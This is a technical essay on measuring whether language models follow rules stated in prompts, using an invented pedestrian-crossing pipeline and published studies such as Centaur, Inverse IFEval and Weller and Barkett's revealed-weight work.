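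In the separate requests, Lei and Cooper varied what the prompt revealed about the curve: nothing, only that it was nonlinear, its family (such as quadratic), or its family with further details. Another version named the wrong family. They measured the error of the predictions and how often the predicted curve fitted the true family better than the alternatives. Naming the correct family improved both scores compared with saying that the family was unknown. Naming the wrong family worsened the fit and made the predicted curves match the true family less often. Adding further correct details improved recovery of the family again. Saying only that the curve was nonlinear did little for the fit, so rules that give only a direction may also do little.

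Lei and Cooper compared separate requests with one joint request, using six models and collecting 50 answers per condition. When the models answered separately, the warning about ambiguity had a much larger effect than the unrelated warning about food, but its effect shrank with a joint request. The joint answers formed smoother curves but were less often compatible with the known points and the stated family, probably because each answer became part of the context for the next. Lei and Cooper measured the shrinkage only with the warnings, so it is uncertain whether joint requests would weaken the effect of a correct or wrong description of the curve as much.

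In another experiment, GPT-5.4 helped choose battery designs from a pool of 200. Adding advice about the physics cut the average gap to the best design's score from 0.131 to 0.050, where the maximum score was 1.21. The model found the best design in eight of ten runs with the advice and five without it. The advice seems to be a useful expert prior, though its emphasis may have contributed to the improvement. It included capital letters and an instruction not to ignore it, and Lei and Cooper did not test an equally urgent but irrelevant message in this experiment.

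A tester should therefore send records the same way the pipeline will. If the pipeline sends fifty at a time, a test with single records may overstate the rule's effect. Presenting the same information in a different order could also change the models' predictions, so the fields in a record should stay in a fixed order.

### Measuring the noise

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses among candidate tokens. At zero, the model picks the most probable one, but identical prompts can still produce different answers because graphics processors round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the calculations depends on what else is running. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of identical runs at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. Altering the inputs raised these figures to 57% and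 27%. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of zero.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Reproducibility*) ran identical prompts 50 times on four open-weight models and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. The raw scores from which the models calculate probabilities varied by similar amounts whatever the probability. This is another reason to work in log-odds, where this noise should be similar for a record at 50% and one at 95%.

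Stated probabilities can be much noisier. In Yamin and colleagues' medical tasks, identical prompts gave probabilities with an average standard deviation of about 0.10. Near a prediction of 40%, this equals about 0.40 in log-odds, and the difference between two such predictions has a standard deviation of about 0.57.

They also compared the standard prompt with one that told the model its answers would be scored by squared error. For Llama, the typical difference between the two was 0.218, well above the roughly 0.14 that independent noise would produce. For the other models, it was between 0.07 and 0.11, less than independent noise of the reported size should produce. The reruns for these models may not have been fully independent, but there is no sign that mentioning the scoring rule changed their answers.

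A pilot for the invented pipeline could run each of 30 records ten times with an identical prompt, then ten times with different paraphrases of the rule. The spread across the identical runs measures the noise, and any extra spread across the paraphrased runs comes from the wording. A test that uses only one phrasing of the age rule measures the effect of that phrasing. Adding records would reduce the noise in the average, but the result would still depend on the wording.

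Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise in a test, because this changes the model's behaviour and can bias the result. In one of his examples, a model that averages two-thirds correct at the normal temperature scores three-quarters at zero. He recommends averaging repeated answers instead, or using token probabilities where the task allows it.

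### How many pairs of predictions

A rule test compares two predictions for the same record, one with the rule and one without. Pairing removes the differences between records, which are usually much larger than the effect of a rule. The number of pairs needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting and on how much the paired differences vary.

Suppose the smallest effect of interest in the invented pipeline is 0.15 in log-odds, enough to move 40% to 36.5%, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The tester wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if it does not. These choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 on the normal curve:

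n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.8 / 0.15)² ≈ 223 pairs

The 223 pairs require 446 predictions. If the predictions had a standard deviation of 1.2 across records, a test that used different pedestrians with and without the rule would need about 1,005 pedestrians in each group. About a dozen pairs would be enough to detect the full age effect of 0.69, so most of the 223 are needed only to detect a weak effect. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, uses the same formula in reverse to find the smallest difference each benchmark can detect.

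The 0.8 should come from the pilot, with some margin added, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends. An estimate from 30 pairs can easily be off by an eighth, and if the true value is 0.9 rather than 0.8, the test needs 283 pairs.

Repeating each prediction is less efficient than adding records. If 0.57 of the 0.8 is rerun noise and the rest is real variation between records, averaging four runs of every prompt cuts the requirement to about 139 pairs but takes 1,112 predictions instead of 446. Repeats make sense when records are scarce, for example when the data include few older pedestrians.

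The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but records from the same street may not be. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error (the uncertainty of the average). With 223 records from a few crossings, the tester should group the records by crossing when calculating the standard error, or the result will look more certain than it is.

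Checking that the age rule doesn't affect results for younger pedestrians needs a different calculation, because failing to find an effect may just mean that the test was too small. The tester can instead use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects outside ±0.15. With the same standard deviation and no true effect, this takes about 244 pairs for 80% power.

### Testing many rules at once

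Four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For the invented pipeline's four rules, this raises the required sample from 223 to about 317 pairs per rule.

The required sample size grows with the number of comparisons. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares 37 models as simulated survey respondents, or 666 pairs of models. With 100 respondents, the smallest reliably detectable difference was 0.28 standard deviations for a single comparison and 0.48 after a similar correction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searched for factors that influence models' decisions but that the models don't mention, tested 30 to 190 candidates per model and needed 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs in its final stage. The effects it found averaged 3.4 percentage points,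 which would be about 0.14 in log-odds for a prediction near 40%.

The correction guards against false positives when a tester runs many tests and reports whichever rules seem to work. A developer who will release the pipeline only if every rule passes risks instead holding back a pipeline whose rules all work. If all four rules work and each independent test has 80% power, all four will pass only 41% of the time. Raising the power of each test to 95% increases this to 81% and requires about 370 pairs per rule at the uncorrected 5% level.

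### Fixing the pass marks beforehand

Someone who has seen the results can usually find a method under which the rule passes. The tester should therefore write down the model version, the prompts, the records, the method of reading the probability and the pass marks before the main run. The invented age rule could have these marks, each judged by a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) except where the table says otherwise:

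| Question | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Does the rule lower predictions for people aged 65 or over? | The whole interval is below zero |
| Is the gap between older and younger pedestrians about right with the rule in place? | The whole interval is between −0.41 and −1.10 |
| Does the rule leave other predictions alone? | The equivalence test rules out effects beyond ±0.15 |
| Does the exception hold? | The gap for people already in the road is between 0 and −0.2 |

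If the model already has the right gap without the rule, the tester should record that separately from a failure on the first mark.

The plan should also specify how to handle refusals and other answers the software cannot read, and whether "0.5" means 50% or half a percent. If a model refuses more often when the prompt mentions age, dropping the refusals would change which pedestrians are compared. A limit on unreadable answers, say 2% in either version of the prompt, would catch this.

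Some results will be inconclusive. With 223 pairs, the interval extends about 0.1 either side of the estimate, so an estimated gap of −0.45 would be compatible with values on both sides of the −0.41 limit. The tester can then run more records, but only as many as the plan specified in advance, because adding records until the rule passes would eventually pass a rule that doesn't work.

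## Testing whether a rule changes the predictions

Deleting a rule can show whether it changes the predictions, but a model whose predictions change can still fail to follow the rule when it conflicts with the model's training. The table lists six changes for the invented crossing pipeline, whose age rule here is "Being 65 or over halves the odds of crossing."

| Change | Invented sentence | What the result can rule out |
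|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule | None | If the prediction changes, the model was not ignoring the sentence |
| Use a placebo | "The record gives the age of each pedestrian." | If the rule has a larger effect than this, mentioning age is not the whole explanation |
| Paraphrase the rule | "A pedestrian aged 65 or over has half the odds of crossing." | If the prediction stays the same, the effect does not depend on one wording |
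| Reverse the rule | "Being 65 or over doubles the odds of crossing." | If the prediction turns round, the model was not just repeating what it learned in training |
| Change its size | "Being 65 or over cuts the odds of crossing by 35%." | If the prediction follows the number, the model uses more than the direction |
| Invent a category | "Being in category K halves the odds of crossing." | If the prediction follows the rule, the model can apply a rule that its training does not already support |

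Suppose the tester has two records that differ only in age, 70 in one and 30 in the other, and gets these invented results:

| Prompt | Age 70 | Age 30 | Gap in log-odds | Gap the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 28% | 40% | −0.539 | None |
| Placebo that mentions age | 27% | 40% | −0.589 | None |
| Original rule | 25% | 40% | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Reversed rule | 35% | 40% | −0.214 | +0.693 |

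### Deleting the rule

With the rule in the prompt, the gap between the two pedestrians exactly matches what the expert specified. Without the rule, the gap is still −0.539, so the rule accounts for only the remaining 0.154, or 22% of the specified gap. The deletion test therefore suggests that the model uses the rule almost perfectly.

If the change of 0.154 is larger than the noise, the sentence affected the model's predictions. It doesn't follow that the model used the sentence's claim about older pedestrians, because any mention of age might have had the same effect.

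The tester also has to delete the rule's content wherever else it appears in the prompt. If the prompt includes a worked case in which a 74-year-old waits, the model can still get the age effect from that case after the rule is deleted. Deleting the rule and the case separately, and then together, shows whether either is enough on its own.

### Placebos and what people do with irrelevant text

A placebo rule is a sentence that matches the tested rule in length and tone but should not affect the prediction. A sentence about when the council last resurfaced the road controls for the length of the prompt and the position of the other rules. A neutral sentence about age also controls for drawing attention to the age field. In the invented results, the neutral sentence moves the prediction for the 70-year-old from 28% to 27%, which is about a third of the rule's effect in log-odds. The rule's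 content accounts for the remaining 0.104. With the noise assumed earlier (a standard deviation of 0.8), the tester would need about 464 pairs of predictions to detect this difference.

Webson and Pavlick (2021) ran a similar test on much older models in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* They gave models pairs of sentences and scored them on whether they could tell if the second followed from the first. They wrote more than 30 templates to put around the sentences. Some templates asked the right question, some asked a misleading one, such as whether the text was sports news, and some inserted an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long. When the models also had a few labelled examples to learn from, they learned as fast with the irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions, across every model and dataset, including GPT-3 with 175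 billion parameters. Each model did significantly better with proper instructions than with at least one kind of misleading question, but the more harmful kind varied between models.

Templates with no added text did far worse than the rest. A deletion test would therefore have made the instructions look very helpful, even though a remark about fish stock helped just as much.

Based on this evidence, Webson and Pavlick doubted that models use instructions the way people do, but nobody had checked how people respond to such prompts. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave the prompts to paid online workers and to four models. For the misleading questions, they chose sentences for which the question in the prompt and the usual inference question had opposite answers, so they could tell from each answer which question the person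 or model was answering.

People handled irrelevant text well, answering the inference question correctly 79% of the time when a remark about Middle English inflections separated the two sentences. The four models scored between 67% and 83%. When the question was misleading, people mostly answered the question they were asked, while T0++ and Flan-T5, and to a lesser extent GPT-3.5, tended to answer the inference question instead. GPT-4 was closer to the human pattern but inconsistent. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it still answered the inference question every time.

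Webson and colleagues therefore reject the earlier inference from irrelevant prompts but uphold the one from misleading prompts. Similarly, in a prediction pipeline, a model that forecasts well with a placebo in place of the age rule may just be doing what a sensible person would do without guidance. The placebo is a useful baseline for the real rule, but testing whether the model follows the prompt requires a rule that calls for a different answer from the one the model would give anyway.

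### Paraphrasing and reversing the rule

Before reversing the rule, the tester should restate it in several ways that mean the same thing. "Half as likely to cross" is easily mistaken for "half the odds", but it would lower a 40% probability to 20% instead of 25%. If the gap stays near −0.693 with every wording, the result doesn't depend on one particular phrase. It could still depend on what the model learned in training, because all the paraphrases describe an effect in the same direction.

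The reversed rule doubles the odds for older pedestrians, so the prediction for the 70-year-old should rise from 28% to 57%. In the invented results it rises only to 35%. The log-odds gap between the older and younger pedestrians should have moved by 1.232, from −0.539 to +0.693, but it moved by 0.325, or 26% of the way. The model evidently reads the rule, since the prediction goes up, but it still gives the older pedestrian a lower chance of crossing than the younger one, which the deletion test did not reveal.

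The tester can also compare the reversed rule with the original. Both sentences mention age and are almost the same length, so those effects should largely cancel out. The gaps differ by 0.480, which is 35% of the 1.386 difference that the two rules imply. This is higher than 26% because it includes the model's small shift towards the original rule, which its predictions already agreed with.

Reversing a rule also takes fewer pairs to test than deleting it, because the predictions have much further to move. Detecting the shift of 0.325 from reversal would take about 48 pairs, compared with about 212 for the shift of 0.154 from deletion.

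The reversed sentence should change as few words of the original as possible, in this case only "halves" to "doubles". The tester also has to reverse or remove anything else in the prompt that supports the original rule. For example, if the 74-year-old in the worked case still waits, the prompt contradicts itself, and the test measures how the model resolves the contradiction.

If the model does not use the rule, its prediction would stay at 28% when the rule is reversed. If the prediction fell below 28%, the model would probably be responding to the mention of age and using the direction it learned in training instead of the one in the rule.

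### The Centaur dispute

A dispute over a model of human behaviour shows how hard deletion and replacement tests can be to interpret. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Each prompt contains an experiment's instructions, followed by a record of what one participant saw and chose, and Centaur predicts the next choice.

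Binz and colleagues scored each model by the average negative log of the probability it gave to participants' actual choices, so lower is better. On participants left out of Centaur's training data, Centaur scored 0.44 and the original Llama 0.58, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 64% and 56% for the actual choice. Centaur also beat specialised cognitive models in all but one of the experiments that compared them. It did better than Llama on a familiar task with a new cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships), on a task with a changed structure, and on logical reasoning, a domain absent from its training data. Binz and colleagues concluded that a single model can capture human behaviour across a wide range of domains.

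Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depended on the instructions. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had fitted human behaviour best and altered the prompts in one of three ways: removing the instructions, removing everything except the sequence of choices, or replacing the instructions with one to always choose the letter J.

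With no instructions, or when told to choose J, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and better than Llama on two. With only the sequence of choices, it beat the specialised models on two tasks. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions. However, on every task it predicted choices significantly better with the intact prompt than with any altered one.

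The instruction to choose J is a poor substitute for a reversed rule because the rest of the prompt contradicts it. Centaur's task was to predict a particular person's choices, and the transcripts came from people who had received the real instructions. After seeing someone press both I and J over fifty rounds, a good forecaster would conclude that the person had not been told to press J. Liu and Ding also measured only how well Centaur predicted the human choices. Its score got worse with the false instruction, which is what would happen if its predictions had shifted partly towards J.

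Centaur may perform well without instructions because people's choices can often be predicted from their earlier ones, for example when they repeat themselves. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attribute much of Centaur's advantage to such patterns. They found that Centaur beat specialised models in some tasks even without a task description, and did worse than those models in other tasks when it wasn't given the history of choices.

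Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a related weakness by making Centaur continue from its own choices instead of a person's. In one task, one option's chance of paying off dropped from 80% to 20% halfway through. Centaur was slow to switch, and in some runs it never did, although it predicted the choices of a simulated learner in the same task better than Llama did. In another task, Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues examined its choices round by round and found that, unlike people, it didn't explore more when it had more rounds left.

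This weakness should matter less where earlier choices don't influence later ones. Centaur's simulated choices were still useful for discovering theories in a task with independent rounds, and *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) gives that independence as one plausible reason. The task was also similar to one in Centaur's training data.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues more broadly that nobody has tested Centaur severely, that the model lacks basic human limitations, and that it therefore behaves in wildly implausible ways under absurd instructions.

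In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, defended the wider programme against Liu and Ding. He noted that Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks and that Centaur still performed best with intact context, but he thought "they've done enough to shift the burden of proof". Centaur's creators had not responded to Live Science by publication.

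*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports the broadest test so far. Oh and Gobet trained smaller models on Centaur's data and removed parts of the prompts in stages. The table shows how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained, averaged over eight models and 27 experiments.

| Prompt | Share of the advantage that survived |
|---|---|
| Intact | 100% |
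| Instructions removed | 84% |
| Details of what people saw and the feedback they got also replaced by generic words | −12% |
| Choice history with a minimal instruction | −26% |

The choice history is therefore not enough on average, although Oh and Gobet confirm that it helps a great deal in the two tasks of this kind that Xie and Zhu examined. The models with negative figures must have made confident mistakes, because a model with no useful information could match guessing by spreading its probability evenly. The stripped prompts were unlike anything in their training, which may explain part of the drop.

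Liu and Ding's finding about instructions still held. Removing the instructions reduced the models' advantage by only 16%. But this small reduction doesn't show that the models ignore instructions, because the rest of the transcript often reveals the task, just as the age field lets the invented model predict 28% without a rule. To find out whether the models use the instructions, a tester would have to change them in a way that changes what people do, run the altered experiment with real people, and check whether the models' predictions change to match.

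### Instructions that contradict training

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions with instructions that go against the habits models acquire in training. In one type, the model must give deliberately wrong answers, for example by getting exactly five of ten easy questions right. The table gives some of the English scores as percentages. "Thinking" models reason in writing before they answer.

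| Model | All eight types | Counterfactual answering | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 75.7 | 82.1 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5-high | 73.7 | 76.5 | 75.3 |
| Claude-4-Opus-Thinking | 67.2 | 85.2 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 54.2 | 68.5 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 64.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 40.3 | 51.9 | 21.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4 | 61.7 | 0.0 |

Models differ widely, and their skill at following ordinary instructions doesn't predict these differences well. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, but fifteenth on the inverse version. The thinking version of the same model did much better. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may score higher.

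The overall score is less relevant to expert priors than it looks, because it includes tasks such as writing code without comments and spotting exam questions that have no right answer. The marking is also pass or fail, so a model that moved a quarter of the way towards a rule would fail.

Causal questions are closer to the reversed age rule. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise and then asked whether one event causes another. Guessing would score 50%. When the premise matched what the models had learned in training, such as that heavy rain causes floods, accuracy was 90% or more. When it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy fell to between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted what they had learned, such as by stating that heavy rain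 makes deserts expand, they did little better than guessing. Their answers sometimes followed the premise and sometimes followed what they had learned in training.

A tester who tried only premises that agreed with what the models already knew would have concluded that the models use premises very well. The deletion test of the invented age rule is misleading for the same reason.

### When resisting a rule is good judgement

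A reader could fairly object that a model should resist a false rule. On most streets, older pedestrians don't have twice the odds of stepping out, and someone who had read a lot about traffic would suspect a mistake in the prompt. They might raise their forecast a little, to about 35%, in case the crossing was unusual. On this view, the invented model's 26% is a sensible response to a doubtful claim.

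Models sometimes stick to familiar answers even when there is nothing to judge, so good judgement cannot explain every case of resistance. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on counting repeated letters. The model did well when the answer was a multiple of ten but got most other lengths wrong every time. When asked to decode a word by shifting each letter back by one, it worked out the letters of "infidel" correctly but then wrote "infield". Telling it not to rely on prior knowledge greatly improved its accuracy on some tasks, so a bias toward common answers caused at least part of the problem.

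Models don't always resist false information either. In Lei and Cooper's experiments, they used even a wrong description of a curve.

To find out whether good judgement explains the result for the age rule, the tester can vary the size of the effect within the range the expert considers plausible. The invented expert accepted any log-odds effect from −0.41 to −1.10, which multiplies the odds by between 0.66 and 0.33. The model could not have learned in training whether the right multiplier for this crossing was 0.35 or 0.65, so it has no good reason to accept one and reject the other. The table shows what three kinds of model would predict for the 70-year-old.

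| Odds multiplied by | Applies the rule in full | Gives every rule 26% of the weight | Uses only the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 18.9% | 25.4% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 27.2% | 25% |
| 0.65 | 30.2% | 28.6% | 25% |
| 2 (reversed) | 57.1% | 35.0% | 35% |

The invented model predicted 25% with the original rule and 35% with the reversed one. This doesn't fit a model that gives every rule the same 26% weight and the rest to its prior estimate, which would have predicted 27.2% with the original rule. Two other explanations fit. The model might use only the rule's direction, or it might apply plausible rules in full and discount implausible ones, which would be good judgement. Testing multipliers of 0.35 and 0.65 would distinguish the two, because a model that uses only the direction would predict 25% both times, while one that discounts implausible rules would predict about 19% and 30%.

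An invented category deals with the objection more directly, because the model has no prior knowledge about it that could conflict with the rule. The tester adds a field called "category" to the records and assigns K or M at random, so the label is unrelated to age, weather or anything else. Without a rule, the predictions for the two categories should be the same. If they aren't, the letters have some association for the model, and the tester should choose others. The tester then states that being in category K halves the odds of crossing and, in a separate run, that it doubles them.

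Suppose the invented model predicts 40% for both categories without a rule, 27% for K when the rule halves the odds, and 55% for K when the rule doubles them. It has moved 85% and 87% of the way to the predictions the rules imply. The model can therefore apply a rule of this form in either direction, and its weak response to the reversed age rule must come from its own prior about older people. If it had moved only a quarter of the way for category K too, the model would have trouble applying rules in general, and good judgement would not explain its weak response to the age rule.

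The closest published evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) swapped the payoffs, so that "defect" did what "cooperate" normally does. A model that followed the stated payoffs would swap its choices. In a neutral version, X stood for "cooperate" and Y for "defect". Ong ran each version 20 times and recorded how often the models defected in the first round. The table shows the results when the models reasoned before choosing.

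| How the prompt described the game | GPT-4o, normal payoffs | GPT-4o, swapped | Mistral-Nemo, normal payoffs | Mistral-Nemo, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as the prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unnamed, with "cooperate" and "defect" | 0% | 35% | 10% | 15% |
| Neutral choices X and Y | 5% | 100% | 11% | 75% |

When the prompt named the game, neither model responded to the swapped payoffs. Both defaulted to a famous strategy that begins by cooperating. With neutral labels, GPT-4o followed the swapped payoffs every time. It is hard to defend ignoring the swap as good judgement, because the prompt defined the game and the models had no outside basis for rejecting the payoffs.

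Reasoning didn't reliably help. In the unnamed game, GPT-4o defected in 70% of runs without reasoning and 35% when it reasoned first. With 20 runs each, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eighteen. With X and Y, reasoning raised the defection rate from 70% to 100%.

The study is small, and both models are now old. The neutral version also replaced prison sentences with losses of money, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The neutral labels also didn't remove every association, since GPT-4o's output in one run equated Y with cooperation.

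Some failures are likely even with invented categories. The models that Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder tested often went wrong with the new fact about Timmy, although it contradicted little that they knew. A model might also pay more attention to an unfamiliar label like "category K" than to an ordinary age field, and so apply the invented rule more fully than it would a real one. Success with category K therefore shows that the model can apply this kind of rule, but the tester still needs to try the age rule itself, with effects of several plausible sizes, to find out whether the model applies it to older pedestrians.

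## Testing how several rules are weighted and combined

A model can respond to every rule in a prompt and still give some far too little influence. A factor's stated weight is the influence the prompt assigns to it, and its revealed weight is the influence a tester estimates from the model's predictions over many records. In the invented crossing pipeline, the stated weights are the log-odds changes specified in the four rules.

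Researchers have estimated revealed weights for human judges for decades. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) describes the method, which is called policy capturing. The researcher collects repeated judgments of cases whose features vary, then estimates how much each feature contributes to the judgments.

### Estimating the weights

The tester starts by building records in which the factors vary independently. Four factors with two values each give 16 combinations. Writing 40 base scenes, which differ in the car's distance and speed, in all 16 versions gives 640 records. Half of them have an older pedestrian, and among those, exactly half are in the rain, half are on an unlit night, and half have the pedestrian in a group. Fields that depend on each other have to change together, so that a record set at night doesn't give the time as 3 p.m.

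The pipeline then predicts every record with all four rules in the prompt, and the tester fits a logistic regression, which treats the log-odds as a starting value plus a weight for each factor that is present:

log-odds of crossing = b + w₁ × age + w₂ × rain + w₃ × unlit night + w₄ × group

Each factor is 1 if present and 0 if absent. If the pipeline stores only yes-or-no answers, software finds the weights that make those answers most probable. If it stores probabilities, the tester can convert them to log-odds and fit the same equation by least squares. Because the records are balanced, that fit's weight for age is the average log-odds of the 320 records with an older pedestrian minus the average of the other 320.

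Probabilities are much more useful here than labels, because a 50% cut-off turns 17% and 30% into the same answer. With labels, the regression can also have no finite best-fitting weights. This happens when the factors predict every label perfectly, and the software then has to penalise large weights to get an answer.

The method also works when a model chooses between options. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) codes each attribute as −1, 0 or 1 for low, medium or high, and predicts the choice between two options from the differences in their attributes. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) applies a version for larger sets of options to language models' immigration decisions.

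Suppose the developer tries a new model in the invented pipeline and gets these results:

| Factor | Stated weight | Revealed weight | Share of the stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | −0.69 | −0.35 | 51% |
| Rain | +0.41 | +0.40 | 98% |
| Unlit night | −0.51 | −0.10 | 20% |
| Walking in a group | +0.34 | +0.34 | 100% |

The standard deviation of 0.8 assumed earlier for paired differences corresponds to about 0.57 for a single prediction, so each revealed weight has a 95% interval of about ±0.09. Four separate comparisons with 223 pairs each would take 1,784 predictions and give slightly wider intervals. The combined design needs fewer predictions because each one helps to estimate all four weights.

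This model gives full weight to the two rules that raise the forecast but underweights the two that lower it. For a younger pedestrian in a group in the rain, the model and the rules both give about 58%. For an older pedestrian on an unlit night, the rules imply 16.7%, but the model gives about 30%. A test that used only daytime records of younger people would not reveal this error.

The revealed weights include any effect the fields alone have on the model's output, so the tester has to run the same 640 records without the rules to measure how much the rules contribute.

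### Interactions and the fit of the regression

The equation assumes that each factor has the same effect whatever else is in the record. A model may not work like that. Suppose it applies only the strongest of the rules that lower the forecast:

| Record | If the effects add | If only the strongest rule counts |
|---|---|---|
| Younger pedestrian, daylight | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Older pedestrian, daylight | 25.0% | 25.0% |
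| Younger pedestrian, unlit night | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Older pedestrian, unlit night | 16.7% | 25.0% |

This model applies each rule in full when the other is absent, but the four-weight regression would give it −0.44 for age and −0.26 for an unlit night, as if it underweighted both. Adding an interaction term, a fifth weight that counts only when the pedestrian is older and the night is unlit, would reveal the problem. Its value would be +0.51. The new invented model has no such interaction. It gives 32% for age alone and 38% for an unlit night alone, so both rules are weak even on their own. Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a single weight. With 640 records, the interval for this one is about ±0.18, and halving it would take four times as many records.

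Rules that depend on two conditions at once seem hard for some models. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) puts rules in prompts so that the right decision is known. Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed the rules in 85–96% of cases overall. When a rule required two conditions together, three of the smaller ones followed it in only 34–48% of cases in one of the two settings, but in at least 96% in the other. The models also applied rules where they shouldn't. When the trigger word was "velvet", they often applied the rule to "velvetwood" too, and got only 28–31% of such cases right.

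Frontier models may have fewer of these problems. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that the failures it documented in March 2026 on rules with exceptions had largely disappeared within months. Its harder replacement set has 20 scenarios, some of which combine three or more difficulties, and three of the four model configurations still failed the same scenario.

The tester should also check how well the weights reproduce the predictions. In the invented example, the equation is exactly right, but the regression explains only about 24% of the variation among single predictions (after removing differences between scenes) because the rest is noise. Averaging the 40 predictions for each of the 16 combinations before running the regression raises the figure to about 93%. If the weights still fitted the averages badly, the model would be combining the factors in a way that four weights cannot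 describe.

A regression that fits a model's judgments well shows that the model is consistent, but the model's weights may still be wrong. *Represented but misread* (2026) measures consistency and correct weighting separately, using an old tool from psychology called the lens model. It also measures the fit on cases left out of the regression, because a regression looks better on the cases used to fit it. In a task on spotting deceptive reviews, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful after post-training (the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), although length and detail had almost no relation to whether a review was truthful. They ignored the use of first-person pronouns, the most informative single cue.

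### Why records from the street spoil the estimate

Real records already exist and contain only realistic combinations, but their factors tend to occur together, as parking lots and shops did in Yang and colleagues' traffic data. If most rainy records are also night records, the regression can separate the effects of rain and darkness only through the few records that have one without the other. A correlation of 0.9 between two factors widens the interval around each of their weights from ±0.09 to about ±0.20, and the estimates can easily have the wrong sign.

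Leaving out a factor is a more serious problem, because collecting more records does not correct the error. Suppose half of the older pedestrians in the invented data use a walking stick, none of the younger ones do, and the model lowers the log-odds by 0.40 when a record mentions a stick. A regression that omits the stick would give age a weight of −0.35 − 0.20 = −0.55. The model would seem to follow the age rule fairly well, even though much of the measured effect came from the stick.

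Making the factors independent also means the regression counts all 16 combinations equally, even though some may be rare on a real street. If the factors interact, the average weights may not describe the cases the pipeline will usually handle. A sensible check is to see whether the weights from the balanced records predict the model's answers on a few hundred real records.

### Putting weights in the prompt and recovering them

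In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) ran a similar test with real decisions. They coded 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights on 45 yes-or-no features, then fitted one regression to the court's decisions and a separate one to each of ten language models' decisions. They then told the models which features the court had treated as strong, moderate or weak indicators, and re-estimated how much weight each model gave each feature.

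Weller and Barkett compared sets of weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the weights have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. Without guidance, the models' scores ranged from −0.21 (GPT-5.4-nano) to 0.84 (GPT-5.4-mini). Stating the court's weights raised GPT-5.4-nano's score by 0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.68. Weller and Barkett say this reliably closes the gap for misaligned models, which slightly overstates the result, since Mistral Large and DeepSeek-v3.2 also started near zero and neither gained significantly.

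Consumer credit decisions from a German dataset gave a different result. Stating the bank's weights moved all five models towards them, but no model's similarity to the bank's weights rose above 0.21. The regressions predicted the models' unguided decisions very well, so the models were weighing the features consistently but differently from the bank. After seeing the bank's policy, they relied more on the applicant's checking account and the length of the loan. They did not rely more on sex and marital status, and four of the five relied less on whether the applicant was a foreign worker. Weller and Barkett leave open whether the models were resisting discrimination or were unable to adopt an arbitrary policy. The selective pattern seems to support the first explanation for those features, but the low similarity overall suggests that the second also applies.

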